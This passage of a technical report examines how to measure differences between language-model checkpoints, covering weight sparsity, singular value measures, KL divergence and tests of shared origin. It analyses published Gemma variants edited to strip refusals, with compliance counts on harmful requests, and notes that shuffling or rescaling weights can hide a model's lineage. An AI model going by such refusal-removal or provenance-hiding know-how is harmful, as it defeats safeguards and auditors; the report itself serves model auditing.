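A claim that training "changed only 1% of the weights" can therefore mostly reflect the file format. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared a Qwen3 model's weights immediately before and after updates in reinforcement learning. Fewer than 1% of the BF16 entries changed each time, while nearly all of the 32-bit ones did. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) similarly reports that about 99% of BF16 weights are identical from one training step to the next. Both figures are for single steps. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) also found more than 99.4% of entries unchanged at each step, but notes that the small updates accumulate in the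 32-bit copy and show up later, so comparing the first and last checkpoints would show many more changed entries.

Some scripts treat an entry as unchanged if it moved by less than a fixed tolerance. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) warns that this miscounts in BF16, because the spacing between representable values grows with the weight's magnitude. With a tolerance of 0.00001, a weight near 0.0005 could move by two BF16 steps and still count as unchanged, while a single step for a weight near 0.02 is twelve times the tolerance. If both files are in BF16, it's simpler and safer to check whether the stored values are identical.

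### How large the change is, and where

Relative edit size compares the change with the original weights:

relative edit size = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W_reference‖

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For example, the matrix diag(2, 1), with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, doubles the first coordinate of a vector and leaves the second unchanged. Setting the first output coordinate to zero turns the matrix into diag(0, 1), so ΔW is diag(−2, 0). The norm of ΔW is 2 and the norm of the original matrix is √5, so the relative edit size is 2/√5 ≈ 0.89.

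Most changes to real models are far smaller. Altaf measured thirteen pairs of published checkpoints, including these:

| Pair | Relative edit size | Entries of ΔW that are exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Instruct version | 1.2% | 14.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B and its Instruct version | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-8B before and after post-training | 8.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B before and after post-training | 12.7% | 1.5% |
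| OLMo 2 1B before and after preference training | 0.4% | 38.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B before and after reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 0.1% |

The smallest edits have the most zero entries, as we would expect if BF16 had rounded many of their changes away. Extra training on mathematics changed the weights by 156% of their original size.

A single figure for a whole model also depends on the averaging method. One Gemma variant differs from its base in 12 tensors, with an average relative edit size of 0.022, and another differs in 620, with an average of 0.0084. The first edit is 2.6 times as large if we count only the changed tensors. But if all 666 tensors have roughly the same norm, the relative edit sizes over the whole model are about 0.003 and 0.008, so the second edit is larger.

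The examiner can arrange the values in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each type of matrix. A typical layer has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and three feed-forward matrices (gate, up and down). The 12 changed tensors in the Gemma variant are two matrices in each of six neighbouring layers. This pattern is obvious in a grid, while a model-wide average would show only a small change.

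### Splitting the change into directions

Two differences of the same size can have very different structures. Singular value decomposition, which *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, a forum post, applies to the differences between fine-tuned models and their bases, writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the component of the input vector along the direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and adds the result to the output along the direction u. The singular values are never negative and are listed from largest to smallest by convention. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank of the matrix, and their squares add up to ‖ΔW‖². In the diag(2, 1) example, ΔW has singular values 2 and 0, so its rank is one and the edit consists of a single piece.

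Two measures summarise the list:

rank-one energy = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

effective rank at 90% = the smallest k for which σ₁² + … + σ_k² is at least 90% of the total

If the singular values are (3, 1, 0), the rank-one energy is 9/10, or 90%. The effective rank is 1 at a 90% threshold and 2 at 95%, so a published effective rank is hard to interpret without its threshold.

"Effective rank" and similar names also refer to several other formulas. Let p_i be σ_i² divided by the sum of the squares, and q_i be σ_i divided by the plain sum. For the same three singular values:

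| Measure | Formula | Value for (3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank at 90% | see above | 1 |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ | 1.11 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ p_i² | 1.22 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ q_i ln q_i) | 1.75 |
| Threshold count | number of σ_i of at least 0.01 × σ₁ | 2 |

Stable rank is the reciprocal of rank-one energy, so a reader who has one for a single matrix can calculate the other. The remaining measures give more weight to the smaller singular values, and converting between them requires all the singular values.

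Rank-one energy is undefined for an unchanged matrix, because the formula gives 0/0, so the examiner has to leave such matrices out of the average. Hurtado averages rank-one energy over the attention output and feed-forward down matrices in the middle third of the layers, while Abliterlitics averages over all changed tensors, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Several of Abliterlitics' averages are also slightly above 100%, the highest at 100.5%, which is impossible by definition. The toolkit's page attributes this to numerical noise, so readers shouldn't treat differences of half a percentage point as meaningful.

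### What a random difference would look like

A rank-one energy of 0.04 looks tiny, but in a large matrix it is a lot. Suppose the entries of a d×d matrix are independent random numbers with standard deviation s. The sum of the squared entries is then about d²s², and the largest singular value is about 2s√d. Squaring that and dividing gives

rank-one energy of noise ≈ 4ds² / (d²s²) = 4/d

At d = 4,096 this is about 0.001, so a value of 0.04 would be forty times the value for noise. Such a matrix has an effective rank at 90% of about 2,100.

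For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the formula becomes (√m + √n)²/(mn). In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it gives 0.0023 for the feed-forward matrices (4,864 × 896 or 896 × 4,864) and 0.015 for the key and value matrices (128 × 896). Each matrix shape needs its own baseline, since the baseline varies more than sixfold even within this small model.

Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 examples of instructions with answers and compared the resulting update with pure noise, the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The first four rows below are percentages of the highest possible rank:

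| Measure | Fine-tuning update | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 92.8% |
| Effective rank at 90% | 54.1% | 71.6% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% |
| Rank-one energy | 4.2% | 0.6% |

The update looks almost like noise by the threshold count, as Altaf first concluded, but it is about seven times as concentrated as noise by rank-one energy. Both results are correct because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and the weak ones together hold most of its energy. Someone who reads only that an update is "97% of full rank" will probably miss the strong directions.

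This baseline is easy to beat, though, so beating it proves little. When Altaf trained two small models on Wikipedia articles with the words scrambled, the top direction held 9% of the energy in one model and 21% in the other, more than after any of the other training runs. Even the difference between two unrelated checkpoints can beat it. The main published base of OLMo 2 1B and the fine-tuned version share no initialisation, yet their difference had a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, compared with 8.0% for the fine-tuned version and its true parent. The examiner can use the baseline to rule out pure noise, but needs other evidence to show that an edit was deliberate or that the reference is the right one.

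### Rounding and the two merged adapters

Rounding also affects the singular values. The errors at different entries are nearly independent, so they behave much like a random matrix added to the true difference. Altaf simulated this matrix for twelve of the thirteen published pairs and counted how many of the update's singular values exceeded the largest that rounding could produce. For Qwen3-8B, 97% did, but only 13% and 3% did for the OLMo 2 preference-training and reinforcement-learning stages, so most of the apparent directions in those two stages could come from rounding.

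Abliterlitics came across a more extreme case. Two of the twelve Gemma variants were rank-2 adapters, which their developer had merged into the base and saved in BF16. A clean merge would leave exactly two non-zero singular values in each altered matrix. The merged checkpoints looked quite different:

| | First adapter | Second adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tensors | 211 | 211 |
| Average relative edit size | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
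| Effective rank at 90% | about 20 | about 20 |
| Energy in the top two directions | 63% | 77% |

Abliterlitics explains that the intended changes were about a tenth of a BF16 step, so most weights rounded back to their old values and the rest changed by a whole step. These scattered changes don't form a low-rank pattern, so they spread the energy over many directions. The problem can't be detected from the number of changed tensors, because that number, 211, matches the number of matrices the adapters targeted.

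The damage to the low-rank pattern may be worse than the table suggests. The toolkit's page describes the effective rank of 20 as the maximum and mentions no singular value beyond the twentieth, so the script probably computed only twenty per matrix. In that case the true effective rank could be in the thousands, and 63% and 77% are shares of the energy in the top twenty directions only. If the rest of the difference behaves like a random 3,840×3,840 matrix, the thousands of omitted singular values hold most of the energy, and the true shares are closer to 3% and 6%. A script can avoid this problem by dividing by ‖ΔW‖², which is the sum of the squared entries and can be computed without any singular values.

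The merged checkpoints should therefore behave much like the base, whatever the adapters do by themselves. Abliterlitics ran its behavioural tests on the base with the adapters kept separate in 32-bit precision, so the KL divergences it measured, 0.049 and 0.150, don't describe the merged files whose weights it analysed. Readers comparing the two sets of results could wrongly conclude that a tiny, nearly random weight change had noticeably shifted the outputs.

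Merging commonly loses some precision. In *Model merging leads to different output*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user found that a model's internal activations changed after a merge and was told that some loss of precision is inevitable. Abliterlitics recommends merging in 32-bit precision and converting the result when saving it. But converting to BF16 rounds away the same small changes. To keep them, the developer has to publish the adapter separately or save the merged model in 32 bits.

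### Comparing the edits of two variants

If the examiner also has a second variant of Base A, the cosine between the two weight differences shows whether they changed the model in the same way:

cosine = Σ (ΔW_A × ΔW_B) / (‖ΔW_A‖ × ‖ΔW_B‖)

The cosine similarity between two edits is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their Frobenius norms. It is 1 if one edit is a positive multiple of the other, 0 if they are orthogonal, and −1 if one is a negative multiple of the other. For the edits diag(−2, 0) and diag(−2, −1), the products add up to 4 and the norms are 2 and √5, so the cosine is about 0.89.

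One of the Gemma variants had cosines of at most 0.06 with all the others, and Abliterlitics concludes from this that someone made it independently. Two random d×d matrices typically have a cosine of about 1/d in size, or 0.00024 at d = 4,096, so 0.06 is far more than chance would produce. It is still very little overlap, because a scaled copy of one edit can account for only 0.4% of the other's squared size (the square of the cosine). The two merged adapters had a cosine of 0.007 with each other, but rounding had erased most of both edits, so this is weak evidence of how similar the original adapters were.

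A cosine over all entries can also miss a few directions that two edits share, because the many weak directions dilute it. Altaf instead takes the 16 strongest output directions of each update and measures how much the two sets overlap. An overlap of 1 means that they span the same space, and random directions give 0.02 to 0.04. Two fine-tuning runs on the same kind of data overlapped by 0.26 to 0.32 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 0.34 to 0.51 in SmolLM2-360M. Runs on different kinds of normal text overlapped by 0.20 to 0.22 and 0.12 to 0.13, respectively. So two variants made with nearly the same recipe can have mostly different strong directions, and a low overlap is poor evidence that their makers used different methods.

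### Why KL divergence doesn't apply to raw weights

KL divergence compares probability distributions, so it can't be applied directly to weights. Weights can be negative, they don't add up to one, and the entries of a matrix aren't alternative outcomes. The formula would take the logarithm of a negative number wherever a weight had changed sign. Some methods assign a probability distribution to each weight, and KL divergence can compare those distributions, but a published checkpoint has only one value per weight.

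When someone reports a "KL divergence between the weights", they have probably computed it between two histograms. They sort all the weights of each model into narrow ranges of values, work out the share h_b of weights in each range b, and calculate

KL = Σ_b h_b × ln(h_b / h′_b)

where h′_b is the other model's share. *fine tuning math*, a DeepLearning.AI lesson, plots two such histograms, one of all the weights before a training step and one of them afterwards. The plot is a reasonable way to show that something moved. A KL computed from it depends on how wide the ranges are, and becomes infinite if the second model has an empty range where the first has even one weight.

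The more serious flaw is that a histogram discards the position of every weight. The matrices diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2) both contain one 2, one 1 and two zeros, so their histograms are identical and the KL is zero. But they double different coordinates, and the relative edit size is 0.63. Randomly shuffling all the weights in a language model would reduce its output to gibberish, but the histogram KL would still be zero.

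Even without shuffling, a change that ruins a model can barely alter the histogram of its weights. Altaf added random noise to each attention and feed-forward matrix of Qwen3-0.6B. The noise was as large as the real post-training update, which is 12.7% of the size of the weights on average. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. If the weights roughly follow a normal distribution, noise of relative size ε changes the histogram by only about ε⁴/4 nats, or 0.00007 here. The noise also changed the entropy effective rank of the full weight matrices, another summary that people compute for each model separately, by only 0.5%. The real post-training update changed this rank by 0.13% and raised the score to 64.5%.

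## How weight change and output change are related

Altaf's noise experiment showed that two weight changes of the same size can have opposite effects on a model's abilities. A model's outputs change a lot when its weights move in some directions and barely change when they move in others. For small weight changes, a short formula gives the size of the output change.

### KL divergence for a small change

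Take a model with a single weight θ and change it by a small amount δ. Each token's log-probability has a slope s, the rate at which it rises or falls as θ increases. If s′ is the rate at which the slope itself changes, then

ln p(θ + δ) ≈ ln p(θ) + δs + ½δ²s′

KL(base‖variant) is the average of ln p(θ) − ln p(θ + δ), weighted by the base's probabilities, so

KL ≈ −δ × average(s) − ½δ² × average(s′)

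The first term is zero because probabilities always add up to one, so increases for some tokens are offset by decreases for others and the weighted slopes cancel. For the same reason, −average(s′) equals the average of s², which is the Fisher information F, so KL ≈ ½Fδ². F is large if a small change in the weight shifts the log-probabilities a lot, and zero if the weight has no effect on them.

With many weights, δ is the list of all their changes and F is a matrix:

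KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ = ½ Σ_i Σ_j F_ij δ_i δ_j

The diagonal entries of F show how sensitive the outputs are to each weight, and the other entries show whether the effects of two weights reinforce or cancel each other. For example, if the outputs depend only on the sum of two weights, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves KL at zero.

Suppose a model has two weights and F = diag(100, 0.01). A step of 0.1 along the first axis gives a KL of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats. A step of 1 along the second gives ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005 nats. The second step is ten times as long but produces a hundredth of the KL. A KL of 0.005 nats can come from a step of any length between 0.01 and 1, depending on the direction.

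The two directions of KL are equal to this order of approximation, so KL(base‖variant) and KL(variant‖base) nearly agree for similar models. The formula is more useful for understanding than for computing, because the full matrix for a model with 12 billion weights would have about 1.4 × 10²⁰ entries, and anyone who has both models can measure KL directly.

### Where the approximation fails

The formula uses the sensitivity at the starting point, and that sensitivity changes as the weights move. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and its only weight is the difference between their scores. Then F = p(1 − p), where p is the first token's probability.

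| Starting p | Change in score difference | KL from the formula | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.9975 | −6 | 0.044 | 0.68 |

The last row matters most for modified models. The base gives the first of the two tokens a probability close to 1, so small changes in the score hardly affect the probabilities and F is tiny. A large change makes the two tokens equally likely, and the formula underestimates the KL by a factor of 15. The same applies to a model that almost always opens its answer to a certain kind of request with a refusal.

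A second problem with large edits to deep networks is that the effects of changes in several layers don't simply add up, because a change in layer 10, for example, alters what layer 11 receives.

F also depends on the prompts. A weight change in a given direction may barely affect the outputs on encyclopedia text but change them a lot on medical questions, or on a rare trigger phrase that no prompt set contains.

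### Different weights, identical outputs

Two models can have very different weights and still behave identically. For example, reordering a network's hidden units changes its stored weights but not its outputs. Suppose one hidden unit has an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3, and another has 1 and 5. For an input of 1, the network gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. Swapping the units changes all four stored weights, with a relative edit size of 0.51, but the network still gives 1 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 11, and its outputs for all other inputs are unchanged too.

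Randomly reordering the rows of a real feed-forward matrix, which are largely unrelated, produces a relative edit size of around √2, or 141%. By comparison, post-training moved the weights of Qwen3-8B by 8.4%. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 4,864 hidden units in each feed-forward part, and the number of ways to order them has more than 15,000 digits.

Rescaling can also change the weights a lot without changing the output. In most current models, the feed-forward part multiplies the output of the up matrix by a gating value and passes the product to the down matrix. Multiplying the whole up matrix by 8 and dividing the down matrix by 8 changes them by 700% and 87.5% respectively, but the factors cancel, so KL is zero. Because 8 is a power of two, only the exponents of the BF16 numbers change, so even the rounding errors stay the same unless a number leaves the format's range.

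Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't shuffle units or rescale whole matrices by such factors. If an examiner finds a very large weight difference but no difference in outputs, somebody may have transformed the weights deliberately, perhaps to hide where they came from.

### Weights that drift while the outputs stay put

Training also produces large weight changes with little effect on the outputs, though less neatly. Kishino and colleagues followed Pythia models from step 120,000 to step 130,000, near the end of their training. They measured how the squared distance from the starting checkpoint grows with the number of steps, both for the weights and for the log-likelihood vectors, whose squared distance is proportional to their estimate of KL. Each grows roughly as a power of the number of steps:

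| Model size (parameters) | Exponent for weights | Exponent for log-likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.92 | 0.33 |

A random walk has an exponent of 1, so training for ten times as many steps makes the squared distance ten times as large. With an exponent of 0.2, the squared distance becomes only 1.6 times as large.

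If the weights wandered equally in all directions and F stayed the same, then under the formula KL would also grow with an exponent of 1. The much slower growth suggests that the weights wander mostly in directions where F is small, and that training keeps pulling them back in the directions that affect the outputs. Outputs that fluctuate from checkpoint to checkpoint around a nearly fixed average would also lower the exponent.

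Kishino and colleagues point to the symmetries of hidden units, which let many sets of weights produce the same outputs, and to the associated flat directions. They call this explanation preliminary. Reordering of the units seems an unlikely mechanism, because swapping two units usually takes a large jump and training moves in small steps. The evidence comes from one model family, with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, so each exponent is estimated from about ten distances. The quantisation results suggest that their KL estimates may be too high, but an error that multiplied every estimate by the same factor wouldn't change the exponents.

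### Similar outputs, different internals

Two models can also have nearly identical outputs but work differently inside. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies the last step of a language model, where the model compares its final hidden vector with a stored vector for each token. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then a linear transformation turns one model's hidden vectors into the other's. A linear rule can therefore read the same information from either model's hidden vectors.

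They proved that this guarantee no longer holds when the outputs are only close. Their proof starts with a model whose hidden vectors form clusters, one for each most likely token. A second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement, with the token vectors rearranged to match. Both models give the highest probability to the same token for every input, but each cluster has different neighbours. Making the token vectors longer moves nearly all the probability to that token in both models. The models then differ only in how they divide the tiny remaining probability among the other tokens, which adds little to the KL divergence.

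In a simulation, increasing the length of the token vectors from 3 to 18 reduced KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The similarity of the hidden vectors stayed at or below 0.001 throughout, on a scale where 1 means that one set is a linear transformation of the other.

Their experiment with trained networks is weaker evidence for this claim. They trained two image classifiers with similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, and found a similarity of only 0.55 between the classifiers' hidden vectors. But the KL divergence between the classifiers was about 1.1 nats, so their outputs weren't close. The experiment shows that two models can perform equally well and differ internally, which is less surprising.

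The follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, asks what would restore the guarantee. One answer is to compare the models' raw scores, after subtracting each model's average score, because small differences in all the scores do imply similar hidden vectors. KL gives some control over the scores if no token's probability falls below a minimum τ:

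squared score distance ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL

This limit is nearly useless for a language model. With a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, a minimum probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and a KL divergence of 0.001 nats, it still allows each score to differ by about 280, which corresponds to probability ratios far larger than a language model needs.

The same paper trained small "student" networks to imitate a teacher. On images of birds, the students trained to minimise KL identified the species as well as the teacher did. But their hidden vectors had almost none of the teacher's linearly readable information about attributes such as crest colour. A linear classifier did only slightly better than the 3% expected from guessing. Students trained to match the teacher's raw scores kept much more of that information. They also reached a lower KL than the KL-trained students, so the experiment compares training methods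 and doesn't isolate what happens at equal KL.

Both papers concern only the final layer, and the students didn't start from a copy of the teacher's weights. Most variants do start from the base's weights, and a lightly fine-tuned model probably keeps most of the base's internal organisation. An examiner can check this by comparing the weights or hidden vectors, but a low KL isn't enough to show it.

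### Undoing part of a fine-tune

Restoring some of a variant's weights to their original values directly tests which changes matter. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, using versions of LLaMA-3-8B that they had fine-tuned on factual questions. They sorted the training questions into five groups by how often the base model already completed the fact correctly, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. They then ranked the weights by relative change, |new − old| / |old|, and restored the most-changed weights first.

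For the models trained on 1,920 questions, accuracy on new questions about the same topics was:

| Weights restored | Base never correct | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 52.4% | 58.8% | 57.7% | 55.2% |
| 20% | 54.8% | 58.3% | 62.2% | 58.9% | 58.7% |
| 40% | 55.4% | 22.1% | 60.0% | 6.9% | 56.5% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Restoring 20% of the weights removed about 92% of the total relative change and improved all five models, most of all the one trained on facts absent from the base model. Restoring 40% removed only another 4 or 5 percentage points, but accuracy collapsed in two of the models. By 60%, all five were useless. Perhaps the remaining changes encoded the question-and-answer format, without which a model can't answer even with facts it has stored.

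Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the updates don't contribute to the model's knowledge. Their measure, relative change, exaggerates this result. A weight of 0.00001 that doubles has a relative change of 1, while a weight of 0.02 that moves by 0.0005 has a relative change of only 0.025, though it has moved fifty times as far. The ranking therefore tends to put weights that were tiny to begin with near the top, and the restored weights may account for much less than 92% of ‖ΔW‖². The experiment shows that many individual changes were unnecessary or harmful, but not that 90% of the weight difference was.

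Which layers were restored also made a large difference. In a model trained on 240 questions from the 50–75% group, restoring layers 0–3 cut accuracy from 59.1% to 2.8%, while restoring any other block of four layers up to layer 27 left it at about 59%. The pattern was different for the 25–50% group, where restoring the first four layers lowered accuracy by under 6 points and restoring the last four lowered it by about 25.

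### Which measure predicts lost abilities

If KL follows a model's behaviour more closely than weight distance does, it should better predict what a fine-tuned model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this on a small network trained to classify digits and clothes. They fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, using many settings, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. KL(base‖tuned), measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% for the sum of the absolute weight changes and 58% for the largest singular value of the weight change.

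A sum of squared weight changes, each scaled by Fisher information, also reached only 58%. For small changes it should do about as well as KL, so probably either the changes were too large for the approximation or the sum left out interactions between weights.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the share that KL explained fell to 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship in its language models. The correlation between KL and the loss on other tasks was 0.52, which means KL explained about 27% of the variation, and a higher KL didn't always go with more forgetting. The paper estimated KL from only 100 examples, however, and noise in those estimates would weaken the correlation. KL still looks like the better predictor, but how much better probably depends on the models and tasks.

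### Twelve variants of one Gemma model

Abliterlitics' August 2026 comparison of Gemma 4 12B variants is unusual in measuring weights, outputs and behaviour on the same published models. It has not been peer reviewed, and its author is pseudonymous. It covers ten full edits and two low-rank adapters, all meant to reduce refusals, either in general or on one subject.

For each variant, the author computed KL(base‖variant) over the whole vocabulary at the first token of the answer, on 100 harmless prompts. The first attempt returned no valid number for any variant because the software multiplied zero by infinity, and the author fixed this by replacing infinite log-probabilities with −100. The author also ran each variant on 13 benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The author then tested each one on 400 harmful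 requests from HarmBench and used another language model to judge whether it had complied.

In the table, A to J are ordered by number of changed tensors, and K and L are the adapters. The weight columns are empty for the adapters because rounding had largely erased their weight changes from the merged files used in the analysis.

| Variant | Tensors changed | Average relative edit size | Rank-one energy | Mean KL | Median KL | MMLU-Pro, points | Unfinished GSM8K answers | Complied, of 400 |
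|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | – | – | – | – | (50.0%) | 7.6% | 84 |
| A | 12 | 2.2% | 100% | 0.843 | 0.084 | −5.6 | 24.0% | 359 |
| B | 16 | 3.5% | 97% | 0.181 | 0.009 | −6.2 | 8.3% | 305 |
| C | 56 | 2.0% | 100% | 0.064 | 0.004 | −0.2 | 8.0% | 290 |
| D | 58 | 1.1% | 99% | 0.090 | 0.008 | 0.0 | 7.7% | 275 |
| E | 60 | 1.6% | 79% | 0.193 | 0.010 | −0.2 | 8.3% | 183 |
| F | 66 | 1.7% | 100% | 0.087 | 0.006 | −2.0 | 8.6% | 343 |
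| G | 86 | 1.9% | 58% | 0.282 | 0.051 | −1.3 | 6.9% | 324 |
| H | 144 | 2.6% | 19% | 0.532 | 0.128 | −10.8 | 21.2% | 243 |
| I | 329 | 0.9% | 94% | 0.242 | 0.052 | −4.9 | 19.6% | 312 |
| J | 620 | 0.8% | 60% | 2.279 | 0.581 | −22.4 | 38.2% | 268 |
| K | – | – | – | 0.049 | 0.004 | −0.1 | 8.6% | 95 |
| L | – | – | – | 0.150 | 0.015 | −1.8 | 8.3% | 318 |

Edit A changed 12 tensors and has a KL of 0.843, while edit I changed 329 and has a KL of 0.242. If all tensors have about the same norm, A's total weight change is roughly half the size of I's. Abliterlitics concludes that where an edit is made matters more than its size, which fits the Fisher formula.

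The contrast is smaller in the medians, which are 0.084 for A and 0.052 for I. A's KL values add up to about 84 nats over the 100 prompts, and the 50 lowest contribute at most 4.2 of them. Most of the difference between A and I therefore comes from prompts, possibly only a few, on which A's output changed a lot.

Abliterlitics publishes no correlation coefficients, so the rank correlations below were calculated for this report from its figures for the ten full edits. A value of 1 means that both measures put the edits in the same order, and −1 means that the orders are opposite.

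| Mean KL compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Tensors changed | 0.41 |
| Average relative edit size of changed tensors | −0.10 |
| Estimated relative edit size of the whole model | 0.33 |
| Loss on MMLU-Pro | 0.69 |
| Unfinished GSM8K answers | 0.64 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | −0.05 |

With only ten edits, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the correlation for MMLU-Pro does, and barely. Whether broader edits appear to change the outputs more also depends heavily on single edits. Leaving out A raises the correlation between KL and the number of changed tensors from 0.41 to 0.78, while leaving out J instead lowers it to 0.18.

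The variants aren't a random sample of edits, because they were chosen for popularity and recency, and failed edits rarely become popular. Some developers report KL in their model cards and may have picked the version they published partly because its KL was low. At least four of the ten edits also come from one family of tools, so they aren't fully independent.

A link between KL and benchmark losses is plausible despite these problems, since both measure changes on harmless material, but the link is loose. B and E have nearly the same KL, yet B lost 6.2 points on MMLU-Pro while E lost 0.2. G lost only 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro but 16.9 on a test of recognising sarcasm.

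The GSM8K results show a kind of damage that a first-token measurement can't detect directly. A's score fell by 15.1 points, mostly because it failed to finish 24% of its answers. On the problems it finished, it scored 88.0%, against 88.7% for the base. Abliterlitics concludes from this that A's mathematical ability is intact. This may overstate A's ability, because the problems where a model runs out of space are probably harder than average, and leaving them out raises the score.

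KL was measured on harmless prompts, where an edit aimed at refusals is unlikely to change the first token, so its near-zero correlation with compliance is not very surprising. Adapter K, for example, has the lowest KL of all twelve variants, but it complied with 24 of the 67 requests about cybercrime, compared with 7 for the base. Its compliance stayed close to the base's on chemical and biological weapons, harassment and other harmful content.

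Compliance is also hard to measure. A simple keyword classifier disagreed with the judging model by up to 13 percentage points. The judge read the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, and it must have counted some unfinished responses as compliance, because 80 of A's responses had no answer but the judge recorded only 41 refusals. Repeating the KL measurement on the 400 harmful requests would show whether output change is unrelated to compliance or only appeared so because it was measured on the wrong prompts.

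## Checking that the reference is the right one

The measurements so far assume that the reference is the checkpoint the variant was made from. Abliterlitics compared twelve variants known to come from one Gemma model, but the examiner of the unlabelled checkpoint only suspects that it came from Base A. Subtracting the wrong reference's weights still produces a difference, and that difference often looks plausible.

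### What a wrong reference does to the difference

Suppose the variant's real parent is P and the examiner subtracts R instead. Then

W_variant − W_R = (W_variant − W_P) + (W_P − W_R)

Subtracting the wrong reference gives the examiner the modification plus every difference between that reference and the model that was actually modified. For example, suppose instruction training turns a pretrained matrix diag(2, 1) into diag(2, 1.5), and someone then removes the first output coordinate, leaving diag(0, 1.5). Subtracting the instruction-tuned matrix gives diag(−2, 0), which has one direction and a rank-one energy of 100%. Subtracting the pretrained matrix gives diag(−2, 0.5), which has two directions and a rank-one energy of 94%.

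In real models, the unwanted part can easily be the larger one. Suppose a model has a 2% edit, typical of the Gemma variants, and an unrelated 8.4% change, as large as Qwen3-8B's post-training. The total is 8.6%, so the edit barely affects the measured size. The examiner also can't correct a KL divergence by subtracting the KL between the two candidate references, because KL values along a family tree aren't additive.

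If the reference is an earlier release of the right model, the comparison also picks up whatever the maker changed between releases, and the two releases may come from separate training runs. An unknown variant between the reference and the checkpoint likewise adds its own changes. A sibling, another model modified from the same base, can be a more misleading reference. If the checkpoint is Base A plus change X and the sibling is Base A plus change Y, the difference is X − Y. If Y added refusals, the checkpoint will look as though someone had removed them.

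### Testing for a shared origin

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests of whether two models started from separate random weights. Models that started separately count as independent, even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

The tests rely on hidden units having no natural order. Random initialisation and the usual training methods treat all units alike, so a trained model with shuffled units is exactly as probable as the original. The researchers shuffle the first model 99 times and measure how similar each copy is to the second model. If the two models are independent, the unshuffled original is equally likely to take any of the 100 similarity ranks. If the original is more similar to the second model than all 99 copies are, the p-value is 0.01.

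A faster version pairs the hidden units directly. Each unit has a row in the feed-forward up matrix, and the software pairs one model's rows with the other's to maximize their total similarity. The pairing is random if the models are independent, but if they are related, most rows pair with the row in the same position. Combining the results across layers gives a single p-value.

Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the tests found all 69. One of the related models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of training beyond Llama 2, over a third of Llama 2's own training. Its p-value was still too small for the software to represent. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two OLMo models on the same data from different starting weights. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is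 unremarkable among so many.

Output divergence did much worse. The researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, and found that CodeLlama, a variant of Llama 2, diverged more from Llama 2 than the original Llama did, even though the original Llama is independent of Llama 2. So neither a low divergence nor a high one shows whether the reference is right.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat both weight tests by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust test that pairs the units twice, once by their responses in the gate matrix and once by those in the up matrix. A shuffle that preserves the outputs must reorder both matrices in the same way, so the two pairings agree in related models. The test's results are not guaranteed to be valid p-values, but they were spread evenly for the 141 independent pairs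 and close to zero for every related pair. The test still recognised a Llama 2 variant when the researchers replaced any one of its 32 feed-forward parts with a newly trained one.

A positive result means only that the two models share an origin. It doesn't show which came first, or whether both descend from a third model.

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, an open-source tool released in April 2026, has the same limitation. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* lists the five signals it takes from the weights:

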